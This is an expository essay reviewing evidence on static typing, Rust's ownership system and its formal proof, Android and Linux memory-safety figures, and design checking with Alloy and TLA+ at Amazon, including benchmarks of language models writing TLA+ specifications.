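In *Faith, Hope, and Love*, Hanenberg (2010) complained that researchers justified new type systems by proving them sound, although such a proof doesn't show whether developers can use the type system or whether it improves their software. He argued that people are outside the formal system. There are now several kinds of evidence about developers.

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, took 400 bugs that JavaScript projects had already fixed. They went back to the code just before each fix, added type annotations by hand, and ran TypeScript and Facebook's checker, Flow. Each tool reported an error for 15 percent of the bugs, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021) did the same for Python with mypy, in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, and also got 15 percent.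 Mishandled null values were among the most common causes.

Both teams regard this as a low estimate, because these bugs had survived testing and review, and a checker would also have caught mistakes that programmers found and fixed privately. But the estimate is also biased upward, because the researchers knew what each bug was when they wrote the annotations, and a programmer without that knowledge might have chosen vaguer types. The checkers could not have caught about 85 percent of the public bugs.

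In Hanenberg's first controlled experiment, 49 students spent about 27 hours writing a parser in a language he had created for the purpose, with one version that had static types and one that didn't. The types made no measurable difference. The setting was unusual, though, because the language was new and had few tools. The students also wrote a small program from scratch, while the usual argument for types is that they help with large programs that other people wrote.

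A later experiment by Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (2014), came closer to that. Participants worked on existing code that had little documentation. Static types helped them understand it and fix type errors, but not errors in the program's logic. Without types, participants switched between files more often, probably to find out what kind of data a procedure expected. If so, types help partly as documentation, and a type system doesn't have to be sound for that.

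The largest study compared whole languages. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 729 projects in 17 languages and found modestly fewer bug fixes in statically typed languages than in dynamically typed ones.

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce this in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* and found serious problems with the data. Much of the supposed TypeScript code was translation files for user interfaces, which also end in ".ts", and some of it was older than TypeScript. The original study had also identified bug fixes by searching for words like "error" and "fix", but when programmers read a sample of these changes, they judged that 36 percent were not bug fixes. After corrections, only four languages still had a statistically significant association with bugs,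 and the effects were tiny. Ray's team defended their methods in a rebuttal and pointed out that they had warned readers about the small effects.

I side with Berger and colleagues on the data. The dispute also matters for other practices, because Casalnuovo and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Ray's, used a similar word search to link assertions with fewer bugs. But neither side's figures can isolate the effect of types. People choose different languages for different jobs, so comparing Haskell with PHP also means comparing their programmers and programs. The bug-by-bug studies are more informative because they hold the program constant and change only the types.

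### Adoption, and code written by AI

Many programmers have adopted types without waiting for better evidence. GitHub's Octoverse report (2025) found that about 2.6 million people contributed code in TypeScript in August 2025, more than in any other language on the site, including Python and JavaScript. In the 2025 Python Typing Survey, 86 percent of roughly 1,200 respondents said they always or often used type hints. People who answer a survey about typing probably like types more than most, and the GitHub figure partly reflects defaults, since many popular web frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript.

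A type checker suits AI-written code because it needs no specification of the particular program and gives an answer in seconds. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that about 94 percent of the compilation errors in TypeScript written by language models were type errors rather than syntax errors. They then built a system that applies the type rules while the model writes. A language model produces a program in small pieces, and the system blocks any piece that would make it impossible to complete the program without a type error. If the model has written `let total: number =`, for example, the system won't let it assign text to `total`.

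This cut compilation errors by more than half on two sets of short programming exercises. The share of programs that gave correct answers rose much less, since a well-typed program can still compute the wrong thing. Newer models have since overtaken the open models used in these tests, and may make fewer type errors to begin with.

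## Rust's ownership types and the research behind them

Most type checkers don't track which parts of a program are using a piece of memory. A C or C++ program can free some memory and then read it through a pointer that still holds the old address, and attackers use such errors to take over phones and computers. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, has a type checker that rejects such programs before they run.

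The underlying problem also affects proofs. Tony Hoare's assignment rule lets us prove this triple:

{y = 5} x := 6 {y = 5}

Suppose an assignment sets x to 6. It doesn't mention y, so a proof might assume that y stays the same. But if x and y are two names for the same place in memory, which programmers call aliasing, y is also 6 afterwards and the proof is wrong. In a 1974 essay, Tony Hoare compared references to jumps, "leading wildly from one part of a data structure to another". According to *References are like jumps*, a blog post by a Rust contributor, that essay was in a binder of papers that influenced Rust. The binder belonged to Graydon Hoare, who started the language in 2006.

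### From linear logic to Cyclone

In ordinary logic, you can use an assumption as often as you like. From A and "A implies B" you can conclude B, and you still have A for the next step. In 1987 the logician Jean-Yves Girard proposed linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. If you have a coin, and a coin buys a coffee, linear logic lets you conclude that you have a coffee, but not that you have both the coffee and the coin.

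Philip Wadler's 1990 paper "Linear types can change the world!" applied linear logic to programs. A program must use each value of a linear type exactly once. Functional languages usually copy an array to change one item, because other code may still need the old version. If type checking shows that nothing else refers to the array, the program can safely change it in place. Rust's rule is affine, meaning "at most once", so a program may discard a value without using it.

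Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin studied when a program can free memory. Freeing a block's local data when the block ends takes little work, but later code may still use that data. In an example from *Region Based Memory Management*, a block stores the pair (2, 3) in x and returns a function that pairs the first part of x with its input. Given 5, the function returns (2, 5), so the program must keep x after the block ends. Tofte and Talpin's system, first published in 1994, places every value in a region and works out from the program text how long each region must last. The program then frees everything in a region at once.

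In 1998 David Clarke, John Potter and James Noble introduced ownership types for object-oriented languages. A programmer can declare that an engine belongs to a car, and the type checker then stops code outside the car from holding a reference to the engine. Ordinary information hiding is weaker because it hides a variable's name but not necessarily the object the variable refers to.

Cyclone, a safe dialect of C from the early 2000s, combined several of these ideas. Tofte and Talpin's method analyzed the whole program to find its regions. As *The Fascinating Influence of Cyclone* explains, Cyclone instead had programmers annotate regions where data passed between functions, so the compiler could check one function at a time. Nested regions were a poor fit for servers because a server may never leave its main loop, so Cyclone also offered unique pointers. A unique pointer is the only usable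 reference to its object, so the program can free that object at any point.

### What Rust's designers say they used

Rust's resemblance to all this work doesn't prove that the work influenced it. In InfoQ's *Interview on Rust, a Systems Programming Language Developed by Mozilla* (2012), Graydon Hoare said he wanted to revive good ideas from languages of the late 1970s and early 1980s. At the time, Rust still had a garbage collector, which searches for unused memory while the program runs.

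The evidence is best for regions. In *Regions-lite...ish* (2012), Nicholas Matsakis of Mozilla described how Rust could move to a region system. The Rust Project's *Influences* page credits regions to Cyclone and to ML Kit, a compiler that used Tofte and Talpin's method. The project's *Rust Bibliography* lists Tofte and Talpin's paper and two about Cyclone. It also includes a technique called alias burying, with a comment that the designers tried something similar and abandoned it.

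Neither list includes Girard's work on linear logic or Wadler's paper on linear types. However, Matsakis named affine types among the ideas that Rust took from academia. Steve Klabnik, another Rust developer, said in Welcome to the Jungle's *Rust* that the language's borrow checker is based on linear types. Both lists also omit the 1998 paper on ownership types, although the bibliography includes a later paper that Clarke co-wrote. The official list credits C++ for moves, which are described below.

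The closest idea to ownership in program proof is separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed in the early 2000s to extend Hoare's rules to pointers. In this logic, an assertion can also give one part of a proof exclusive use of a piece of memory. This is very similar to ownership, but separation logic may not have influenced Rust, since it appears in neither of Rust's lists.

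Rust 1.0 arrived 28 years after linear logic and 21 years after regions, which roughly fits Tony Hoare's estimate of a twenty-year lag. But the Cyclone language used much of the same theory a decade earlier and never became popular. In *How Rust won*, Levien (2025) attributes Rust's success partly to consistently excellent execution and a strong community.

### Moves, borrows and lifetimes

Each value in Rust has one owner at a time, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value. Assigning a list to another variable moves it:

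```
let v = vec![3, 5, 8];
let w = v;
println!("{}", v[0]);     // error: v no longer owns the list
```

The second line makes `w` the owner without copying the numbers. If both variables owned the list, the program would free the same memory twice. C++ also has moves, but *On Memory Management and Rust* (2017) points out that C++ accepts code that uses the old variable after a move, when its contents are unspecified.

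Code can also borrow a value without owning it. A shared borrow, written `&v`, lets code read the value, and any number of shared borrows can exist at once. An exclusive borrow, written `&mut v`, lets code change the value, but nothing else may use it until the borrow ends. In his slides, Matsakis compares this to a lock that the compiler enforces before the program runs.

These rules make Hoare's assignment rule reliable again. If x is an exclusive borrow, no other usable name refers to the same memory, so changing that memory can't affect y.

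Rust's ownership types also prevent the data races that structured concurrency alone allows. Matsakis gives the example of a sorting program that splits a list and sorts the two halves at the same time. If the programmer mistakenly tells both tasks to sort the left half, the compiler reports an error because both tasks need an exclusive borrow of the same half.

A reference also has a lifetime, the part of the program during which it is in use. The Rust Project's *RFC 2094* distinguishes this lifetime from a value's scope, which lasts until the program frees the value. A reference's lifetime can't outlast the scope of the value it refers to.

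### A program the compiler rejects

This program breaks that rule:

```
1   let r;
2   {
3       let names = vec!["Ada".to_string(), "Tony".to_string()];
4       r = &names[1];
5   }
6   println!("{}", r);
```

The variable `names` owns the list, and its scope ends at line 5. But the program uses `r` on line 6, so the reference would have to outlive the list. The compiler rejects the program with the message that `names` "does not live long enough". Without this check, the following would happen:

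| After line | Memory that held the list | What r refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Contains "Ada" and "Tony" | Nothing yet |
| 4 | Contains "Ada" and "Tony" | "Tony" |
| 5 | Available for other data | The old address of "Tony" |
| 6 | May already contain other data | The program prints whatever it finds there |

A C compiler may accept the equivalent program, which could print "Tony" in every test and later crash or print part of a password. This error is called a use after free. If you delete line 6, Rust accepts the program, because nothing uses `r` after the list is freed.

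In a subtler example from Matsakis's slides, a program takes a reference to a name in a list, adds another name to the list, and then uses the reference to print the first name. If the list has no spare room, adding a name moves the list to a larger block of memory and frees the old block, which leaves the reference pointing at freed memory. A test might miss this if the list has room. Rust always rejects the program, because adding a name requires an exclusive borrow of the list while the reference, a shared borrow, is still in use.

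### What programmers have to write

None of these examples contains an assertion, a proof or an explicit lifetime. As Pearce (2021) describes it, an ordinary type checker examines the program first, and a separate borrow checker then enforces the rules on references. The compiler infers most lifetimes. Programmers need to name one mainly when a function returns a reference and the compiler can't tell which input it comes from:

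```
fn longer<'a>(s: &'a str, t: &'a str) -> &'a str {
    if s.len() > t.len() { s } else { t }
}
```

The name `'a` means that callers can use the result only while both `s` and `t` are still valid. This works like a small contract, and the compiler checks one function at a time, as SPARK's tool does.

Like other contracts, a lifetime annotation can be too strict. The Rust Project's early *Rust Borrowed Pointers Tutorial* has a function that returns one of two values depending on the area of a shape. If the programmer gives the shape the same lifetime name as the values, the compiler rejects a caller that discards the shape before using the result, even though the result doesn't refer to the shape. Leaving the lifetime name off the shape fixes this.

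Matsakis's 2012 proposal needed no lifetime names, because functions couldn't return references. Graydon Hoare still prefers that restriction. In a 2023 post on his journal, graydon2, he wrote that lifetimes "were supposed to all be inferred", and that he would probably have abandoned the experiment once it was clear they weren't. He thinks named lifetimes take more mental effort than they are worth, but he admits his own version of Rust would probably have been unpopular.

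In *Rust for Everyone!*, Crichton also describes a steep learning curve and presents diagrams that show when a program may read, change or give away a value. In a 2023 paper, he and two colleagues reported that learners often couldn't say whether a program the compiler rejected would have caused a memory error. A new textbook chapter with the diagrams raised scores on an ownership test by an average of 9 percent. The result shows that better teaching helps, but the study didn't measure how much longer Rust takes to learn than C++.

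Some safe programs are hard to express under the ownership rules. For example, in a list with links in both directions, two neighbors refer to each item, so neither can be its only owner. Rust's library has types that check the borrowing rules at run time instead. `RefCell` stops the program if code tries to change a value that other code has borrowed. `Mutex` makes each task wait until no other task is using the value, though two tasks can end up waiting for each other forever.

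### Unsafe code and RustBelt

The compiler can't check all of the code in those library types, so Rust has `unsafe` blocks, in which a programmer may, for example, follow a pointer that the compiler can't confirm is valid. The programmer must make sure that no safe code calling the library can cause a memory error.

Unsafe blocks affect many programs that don't contain any. Evans, Campbell and Soffa found in 2020 that fewer than 30 percent of Rust libraries used the keyword `unsafe`, but that more than half relied on unsafe code, often in other libraries they called.

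*References are like jumps* describes a serious mistake discovered about a month before Rust 1.0. A standard library function started a second thread (a task running in parallel) that could borrow data from the first. The function relied on cleanup code to make the first thread wait for the second to finish. But Rust didn't guarantee that cleanup code would run, so a program with no unsafe code of its own could skip it and free the data while the second thread was still using it. The Rust team removed the function.

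Ralf Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues published the main proof of Rust's safety, RustBelt, in 2018, almost three years after version 1.0. To cover unsafe code as well, it takes the approach that Timany and colleagues recommend and defines each type by how its values may behave. The proof has three main steps:

- In separation logic, define what each type allows its holder to do with memory. An exclusive borrow, for example, gives sole access to a piece of memory until its lifetime ends.
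- Prove that each typing rule respects these definitions. This covers all the safe code.
- For each library with unsafe code, prove that its functions do what their types promise.

A program that combines safe code with libraries proved in this way has no memory errors or data races. A proof tool checked every step, including the proofs for `RefCell`, `Mutex` and several other library types. While working on the proof, Jung found that Rust let two threads share a lock's guard object in a way that could cause a data race, and the Rust developers fixed the bug.

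RustBelt covers a core language that resembles Rust, not the real compiler. The 2018 version left out traits (Rust's way of writing code that works for many types) and some of the faster ways for threads to share memory. Unverified libraries can still contain mistakes.

### Android's vulnerability figures

Google started adding Rust to Android as an alternative to C and C++. The Hacker News (2025) gives the yearly counts of memory-safety vulnerabilities, and The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* gives their share of all vulnerabilities for 2019 and 2024. The other figures come from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), an article on Google's own blog.

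| Measure | Baseline | Later or Rust figure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per year | 223 in 2019 | Fewer than 50 in 2024 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% in 2019 | 24% in 2024, below 20% in 2025 |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 1,000 in C and C++ | 0.2 in Rust |
| Medium and large changes later withdrawn | C++ rate | About a quarter of that rate |
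| Time in code review | C++ average | About 25% less |

The first two rows measure more than the effect of Rust. Google writes parts of Android in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe. Vulnerabilities in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, so the total would fall if Google wrote less new C and C++, whatever replaced it.

The share also depends on how many other vulnerabilities people find. If the 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 were 76 percent of the total, there were about 70 others. With 70 others in 2024, even 50 memory-safety vulnerabilities would have been 42 percent of the total, not 24. The other kinds therefore probably became more common, so the yearly count is a better measure than the share.

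The Rust density in the third row is based on a single vulnerability in about 5 million lines. Google found the vulnerability, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in the image library CrabbyAVIF, and fixed it before release. One case is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even if the true rate were five times higher, it would still be about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. The Rust code is newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to search it. That could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of a thousand.

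Unsafe blocks make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the unsafe code seems so much safer than that, but suggests that reviewers examine it more closely and that programmers keep it in small parts of the code that they can reason about separately.

The last two rows compare changes of similar size from the same years, made by groups of developers who overlap considerably. They are a fairer comparison than the densities, which set new Rust against older C and C++. But nobody assigned the languages at random. Developers who chose Rust may have been more skilled or enthusiastic, and changing an old, complicated C++ component may be riskier than working on a new one in Rust.

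### Faults in the Linux kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, needs more unsafe code than most programs because it controls the hardware directly. Linux first included Rust code in version 6.1, released in December 2022. Vander Stoep reports that Android's version of the 6.12 kernel was the first to include a Rust driver in production.

In December 2025 the kernel developers assigned CVE-2025-68260, the first public vulnerability number for Rust code in Linux. The fault was in the Rust version of Binder, which Android apps use to communicate. An unsafe block removed an item from a linked list, and a programmer had written in the comment above it that the item was always either in that list or in no list. But another function moved items to a temporary list and then released the lock, so two threads could change the same links at once and crash the system.

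That comment stated an invariant informally, so the compiler couldn't check it, and the reviewers missed the mistake. Thousands of Linux vulnerabilities are recorded each year, nearly all in C code, but C also makes up nearly all of the kernel. These counts therefore can't show whether Rust is safer there. Linux also has far less Rust code than Android, which makes Rust's vulnerability rate harder to estimate.

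## Checking designs with Alloy and TLA+

Tests rarely produce the kind of unlucky timing that caused the Binder bug in Linux. Alloy and TLA+ are languages for describing a design precisely enough that a tool can search it for cases where it fails, before anyone writes the code. Engineers mostly use them to find mistakes rather than to prove a finished program correct.

### Modeling only the risky parts

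Jackson and Wing argued for this approach in *Lightweight formal methods* (1996). They wrote that proving something usually costs about ten times as much as specifying it, and that many projects can't afford even the specification. They concluded that engineers should model only the parts of a system whose risks justify the effort, in a language simple enough for a tool to analyze. The tool should look for errors automatically, even if that means it can't prove there are none.

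A common objection was that this reduces analysis to testing, which can't show the absence of bugs. Jackson and Wing replied that the real problem with testing is that it "fails to show their presence", because it tries only a tiny fraction of possible cases. An exhaustive search finds bugs much more reliably. Jackson and Wing also admitted that a large system needs several partial models, and that combining them was not well understood.

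### Two processes and a lock

Leslie Lamport, who defended program proof in 1979, later created TLA+. A TLA+ specification lists a system's variables, its starting states and the actions that can change the variables. The model checker TLC visits every state that a finite version of the system can reach and checks the invariants in each one.

Suppose processes A and B share some data that only one of them may use at a time. To use it, a process first tests whether a lock is free and then sets the lock to taken. In simplified notation, with p standing for either process, the actions are:

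```
test(p)    if p is at "test" and the lock is free
           then p moves to "set"
set(p)     if p is at "set"
           then the lock becomes taken and p moves to "using"
leave(p)   if p is at "using"
           then the lock becomes free and p moves to "test"
```

The invariant is that A and B are never both at "using". TLC would start from state 1 and find the following states:

| State | A | B | Lock | Possible next states |
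|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test | test | free | 2, 3 |
| 2 | set | test | free | 4, 5 |
| 3 | test | set | free | 4, 6 |
| 4 | set | set | free | 7, 8 |
| 5 | using | test | taken | 1 |
| 6 | test | using | taken | 1 |
| 7 | using | set | taken | 3, 9 |
| 8 | set | using | taken | 2, 9 |
| 9 | using | using | taken | the invariant is false |

TLC stops at state 9 and prints a shortest route to it, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 9. In this route, A tests the lock and finds it free. Before A can set the lock, B tests it and finds it free too. A then sets the lock and starts using the data, and B does the same. An ordinary test could run the program millions of times without B testing the lock between A's test and A's setting it.

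We can repair the design by making testing and setting a single action, which most processors can do with one instruction. The design then has only three reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them. In one, neither process is using the data and the lock is free. In the other two, one of the processes is using the data and the lock is taken.

A proof in Hoare's style would need a stronger invariant than "never both using". If A were using the data while the lock was free, B could start using it too, and that step would break the invariant. The repaired program never reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out by adding that the lock is taken whenever a process is using the data. TLC visits only reachable states, so engineers don't have to invent the stronger invariant. However, its result covers only two processes, and the number of states can grow exponentially with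 the number of processes.

TLC can also check liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. The repaired lock fails the property that a waiting process eventually gets the lock, because A can repeatedly leave and retake the lock before B gets it.

### Alloy and the small-scope hypothesis

Many designs are difficult more because of their structure, such as the links in a network, than because of timing. *Alloy* (Jackson, 2001) presented a small language for describing such structures. An Alloy model consists of relations, which are essentially tables. If `dept` links employees to departments and `manager` links departments to managers, then `e.dept.manager` gives the manager of employee `e`, or all the managers if `e` works in several departments.

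No algorithm can decide whether every property written in such a language is true. The user therefore sets a scope, which limits how many things of each type the tool considers. With a scope of five, the tool checks every case with up to five machines, five messages and so on. This approach relies on the small-scope hypothesis, that most bugs have a small counterexample. In a 2019 article, Jackson writes that many case studies have confirmed the hypothesis, because a small scope would have been enough to find all the bugs they discovered. This evidence is limited because it doesn't cover bugs that nobody discovered.

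A model can reveal the overflow in Bentley's binary search with a small array, even though the real bug needed more than a billion elements. The model just has to shrink the integers too. If the largest integer were 7, the search could overflow with only six elements.

Even a small scope gives too many cases to check one by one. One relation among five things has 25 possible links, each present or absent, so five such relations have about 10³⁷ combinations. Alloy turns each possible link into a true-or-false variable and builds a formula that is true only when the design's rules hold and the property fails. A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds within the scope. SAT solvers are usually fast because they can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

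### Errors in the Chord protocol

Chord is a protocol for storing data across many machines. The machines form a ring in order of their identifying numbers. Each one records its successor (the next machine in the ring) and a second successor in case the first fails. Chord's designers at MIT advertised its "provable correctness" in 2001, and their paper won an award in 2011 for its lasting influence.

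*Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) described the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy. No published version of the protocol was correct under the designers' own assumptions about failures. The original version preserved none of the properties the designers had claimed as invariants.

One counterexample starts with only two machines, 25 and 60, so each machine's second successor is itself:

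| Event | Successors of 25 | Successors of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60, then 25 | 25, then 60 |
| 19 and 31 join the ring | 31, then 25 | 19, then 60 |
| 19 and 31 fail | 25 | 60 |

When the new machines join, the old ones update their first successors but not yet their second. When the new machines then fail, machines 25 and 60 fall back on their second successors, and each ends up in a ring of its own. The protocol has no way to reconnect them.

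Zave found these errors partly by hand, because Alloy could search only sequences of fewer than five events and a typical counterexample had 20. She worked backward from a bad state and then used Alloy to check the result. According to her website, a later version of Chord has been proven correct.

It isn't clear how much the errors mattered in practice. David Wetherall, who wrote a public review of the paper, pointed out that working systems have to survive worse failures than those in the model, and may have their own ways of repairing a broken ring. Zave looked at the websites of ten Chord implementations and found no mention of which version of the protocol they followed.

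### Ten bugs at Amazon

Chris Newcombe, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), thought formal methods were suitable only for tiny problems until he read Zave's work on Chord. He tried Alloy but couldn't find a practical way to represent complicated data in it. Then he found TLA+ in the appendix of a paper by Lamport. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how AWS went on to use TLA+.

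Tim Rath had designed the part of the database DynamoDB that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. He had tested it with simulated network failures and run it for long periods under heavy load. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. TLC found another bug, which could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest sequence of events that led to it had 35 steps.

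An earlier version of the article, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), lists results for some of the company's more complex systems:

| System | Part modeled | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first fix |
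| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (disk storage) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug |

The engineers found ten bugs using about 3,000 lines of models, not counting those in later fixes and optimizations. They missed a liveness bug because they hadn't configured TLC to check liveness.

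Newcombe and his co-authors had promoted TLA+ within the company, and they didn't compare it with spending the same time on other methods. They say it finds bugs that no other technique they know of can find, but in one of their own examples, months of testing had already exposed the bug. When Bogdan Munteanu modeled that algorithm, TLC found the same bug in seconds and showed that the team's first fix didn't work, so the advantage there was mainly speed. The DynamoDB bug is stronger evidence, because reviews, tests and informal proofs had all missed it.

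In 1996 Hoare suggested that proof methods or model checking might have become good enough to detect obscure errors before they caused failures, and wrote that publishing such a success would be "a major milestone". He recommended looking at areas such as recovery from partial failure, where errors can hide for years. The DynamoDB bug, which the article reported 19 years later, closely fits this description. But Hoare had expected an expert in formal methods to find such errors, and Rath was an engineer who had only just learned TLA+.

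When Newcombe's team presented TLA+ to other engineers at Amazon, they initially avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". They called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

### From the model to the code

Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how anyone could know that the code matched the model. The Amazon team answered, "we do not know". For example, a programmer could still implement the repaired lock with separate steps for testing and setting. The team thought models were worthwhile anyway, because code that correctly implements a broken design is still broken, and because the invariants in a model can become assertions in the code.

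Another Amazon team checked the code itself while working on ShardStore, new software for the machines that store S3's data. ShardStore has more than 40,000 lines of Rust and changes frequently. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team wrote a simple reference model for each component. For example, a lookup table serves as the model for a complicated tree stored on disk. The models are about 1 percent as long as the code.

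The team then runs random sequences of operations on both, much as QuickCheck would:

```
store "a" under key 7
delete key 7
store "b" under key 7
reclaim unused disk space
look up key 7
```

The code and the model must agree after every operation. Here, the last operation should return "b", even though the clean-up may have moved the data to another part of the disk. Hoare's 1972 method would prove this agreement for all sequences of operations, while this method tests as many as time allows. For tests with crashes, the model specifies which recent changes the system may lose. A separate tool tries different orderings of overlapping operations. The team doesn't check crashes during overlapping operations because it hasn't found an effective way to automate this.

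These checks kept 16 issues from reaching customers. The models have stayed up to date, partly because engineers use them as stand-ins for real components in other tests. Specialists wrote the first models and checks, but by 2021 the ordinary engineering team had written 18 percent of all the model and checking code.

A third approach, trace validation, compares the logs of a running system with the model. If a log shows that A took the lock and then B took it before A released it, the code doesn't follow the repaired design. Trace validation works even on software already in use, but it checks only the runs that happened and the events engineers chose to log.

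In 2023, Amazon built PObserve, a trace-validation tool that uses specifications written in P. In this language, engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) explains that the company turned to P because many engineers struggled with TLA+. The 2015 article had said that engineers at every level could get useful results from TLA+ in two or three weeks. The early users may have been unusually keen, since some had taught themselves on evenings and weekends.

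Brooker and Desai report that P helped remove several design errors when S3 began to guarantee that customers always read the latest version of a file they have just saved. They don't say how many bugs PObserve has found. Amazon uses actual proofs for a few security-critical parts. The team behind Cedar, a language for access rules, proved security properties of a Dafny version, then tested the Rust version that customers use against the Dafny one.

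Some failures don't violate any of the properties that engineers normally check. A brief slowdown can make customers' programs retry their requests, and the retries can keep the system overloaded long after the original problem has gone. In 2015 the Amazon engineers knew of no feasible way to predict this with a model. They now use simulations to study it, but Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage.

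### Specifications written by language models

Brooker and Desai expect language models to make specifications easier to write. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on 205 specifications. Models specialized in coding consistently did worse than general-purpose ones, which the paper attributes to patterns learned from ordinary programming languages.

In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave models an English description of a system and ran TLC on the specifications the models wrote. The best model wrote valid TLA+ 87 percent of the time, but a correct specification only 16 percent of the time. Models with publicly available weights wrote correct specifications at most 1 percent of the time. Models score far higher on tests of writing verified Dafny programs, but those tests supplied the specification.

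Passing TLC is sometimes weak evidence that a design works. For example, a model of the lock in which neither process can ever move satisfies the invariant that the two never use the data at the same time. When Bisharat and colleagues also required that the system do something and that the property rule something out, the share of answers counted as correct in one fixed set fell from 10.0 to 1.7 percent.

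The grading can also be too strict, because TLC looks up each property by name. If TLC is looking for an invariant called `TypeOK`, an answer that uses another name fails. Giving the models the names raised the best score from 16 to 26 percent.

The same problem affected a test of whether models had memorized public specifications. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names in 111 tasks with random ones. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28 to 18 percent correct, and GPT-5 from 9 to 7. But 78 of the tasks required at least one name that the description never mentioned. A model might guess a common TLA+ name like `TypeOK`, but not its random replacement. When the researchers instead compared how the specifications behaved, the drop shrank to about 3 points for Opus and to nothing for GPT-5.

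This doesn't rule out memorization. When the researchers trained other models on some of the tasks, those models became better at predicting the original text, and renaming removed only about half of that advantage. So a model that has seen a specification may still benefit from it after someone changes all the names.

The 16 and 28 percent scores also don't show progress between the two papers, because the test sets differ. *TLA+-Bench* removed 46 trivial specifications from its test set of 146, leaving 100. *ALIAS* drew its 111 tasks from the same 146, so at least 11 of those tasks are trivial. Newer models may do better than either score suggests.

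### Use outside Amazon

There seems to be no survey of how many companies use Alloy or TLA+. Lamport lists Intel and Amazon among the users in *Industrial Use of TLA+*, but he has no information about Intel after 2014. The best figures come from Amazon, where a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to AWS slides (2023). Brooker (2024) names DynamoDB, EBS and two other services among those still using TLA+.

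Public examples of TLA+ are scarce. For *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat and colleagues collected 1,614 candidate files from 13 repositories and kept 1,300. Half of those have 23 lines of code or fewer. They didn't try to count every public TLA+ file, so the total is higher.

Brooker and Desai blame the steep learning curve, tools that remain academic, and universities that rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. The knowledge gap extends to testing. They write that many experienced developers who join AWS have never come across deterministic simulation, in which one program controls the timing and message order of a whole distributed system.

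## Whether testing and process explain reliability better

Most programmers have probably never used Alloy or TLA+, and their software still works most of the time. Perhaps reliability owes little to any proof research. Companies inspect code, rerun old tests after each change, collect failure reports, release fixes quickly and keep backup machines ready. On this view, those practices would have made software usable even if Floyd and Hoare had never published anything. Hoare himself gave them most of the direct credit, so the dispute is about whether theory also deserves some.

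### What each explanation predicts

The case for process rests on Hoare's point about rare bugs, which data from IBM support. *Science and Substance* (Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass, 1994) describes data that Ed Adams examined there for nine large products with thousands of years of recorded use. A third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running, the figure Hoare used in his arithmetic two years later. Only about 2 percent would each cause a failure more than once in 50 years.

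Suppose a program with 1,000 such faults runs at 1,000 sites. Each of the 20 or so most frequent faults causes a failure somewhere at least every 18 days, so the company soon hears about it. Each of the 330 or so rarest shows up less than once in five years. By repairing just the 20 most frequent, the company can make the program seem reliable without any theory of programs, even though about 980 faults remain.

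If testing and process mainly explain why software is reliable, a program's reliability should depend on how heavily people have used it and how quickly its makers fix it, and unusual inputs should still cause trouble. If practices from proof research also matter, programs that use them should do better than equally well-tested programs that don't, particularly on inputs nobody has tried. Software should work in ordinary use under either explanation, so the fact that most of it does doesn't favor one over the other.

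### Fagan's inspections

In 1976, IBM's Michael Fagan set out strict rules for reviews in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of about four inspects a design before anyone codes it, and inspects the code before anyone tests it. A moderator, preferably from another project, runs the meeting. One member goes through the logic aloud, taking every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. They record the errors without trying to fix them, and they stop after two hours because people then start to miss errors. Afterwards the moderator makes sure the designer or programmer has corrected every error.

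Fagan tried formal inspections on part of an operating system. In later testing, the inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in less formal walk-throughs. Coding productivity was 23 percent higher than without inspections. People may work harder when they know someone is studying them, so Fagan also took a random sample of work after inspections had become routine, and still found a 22 percent gain in productivity.

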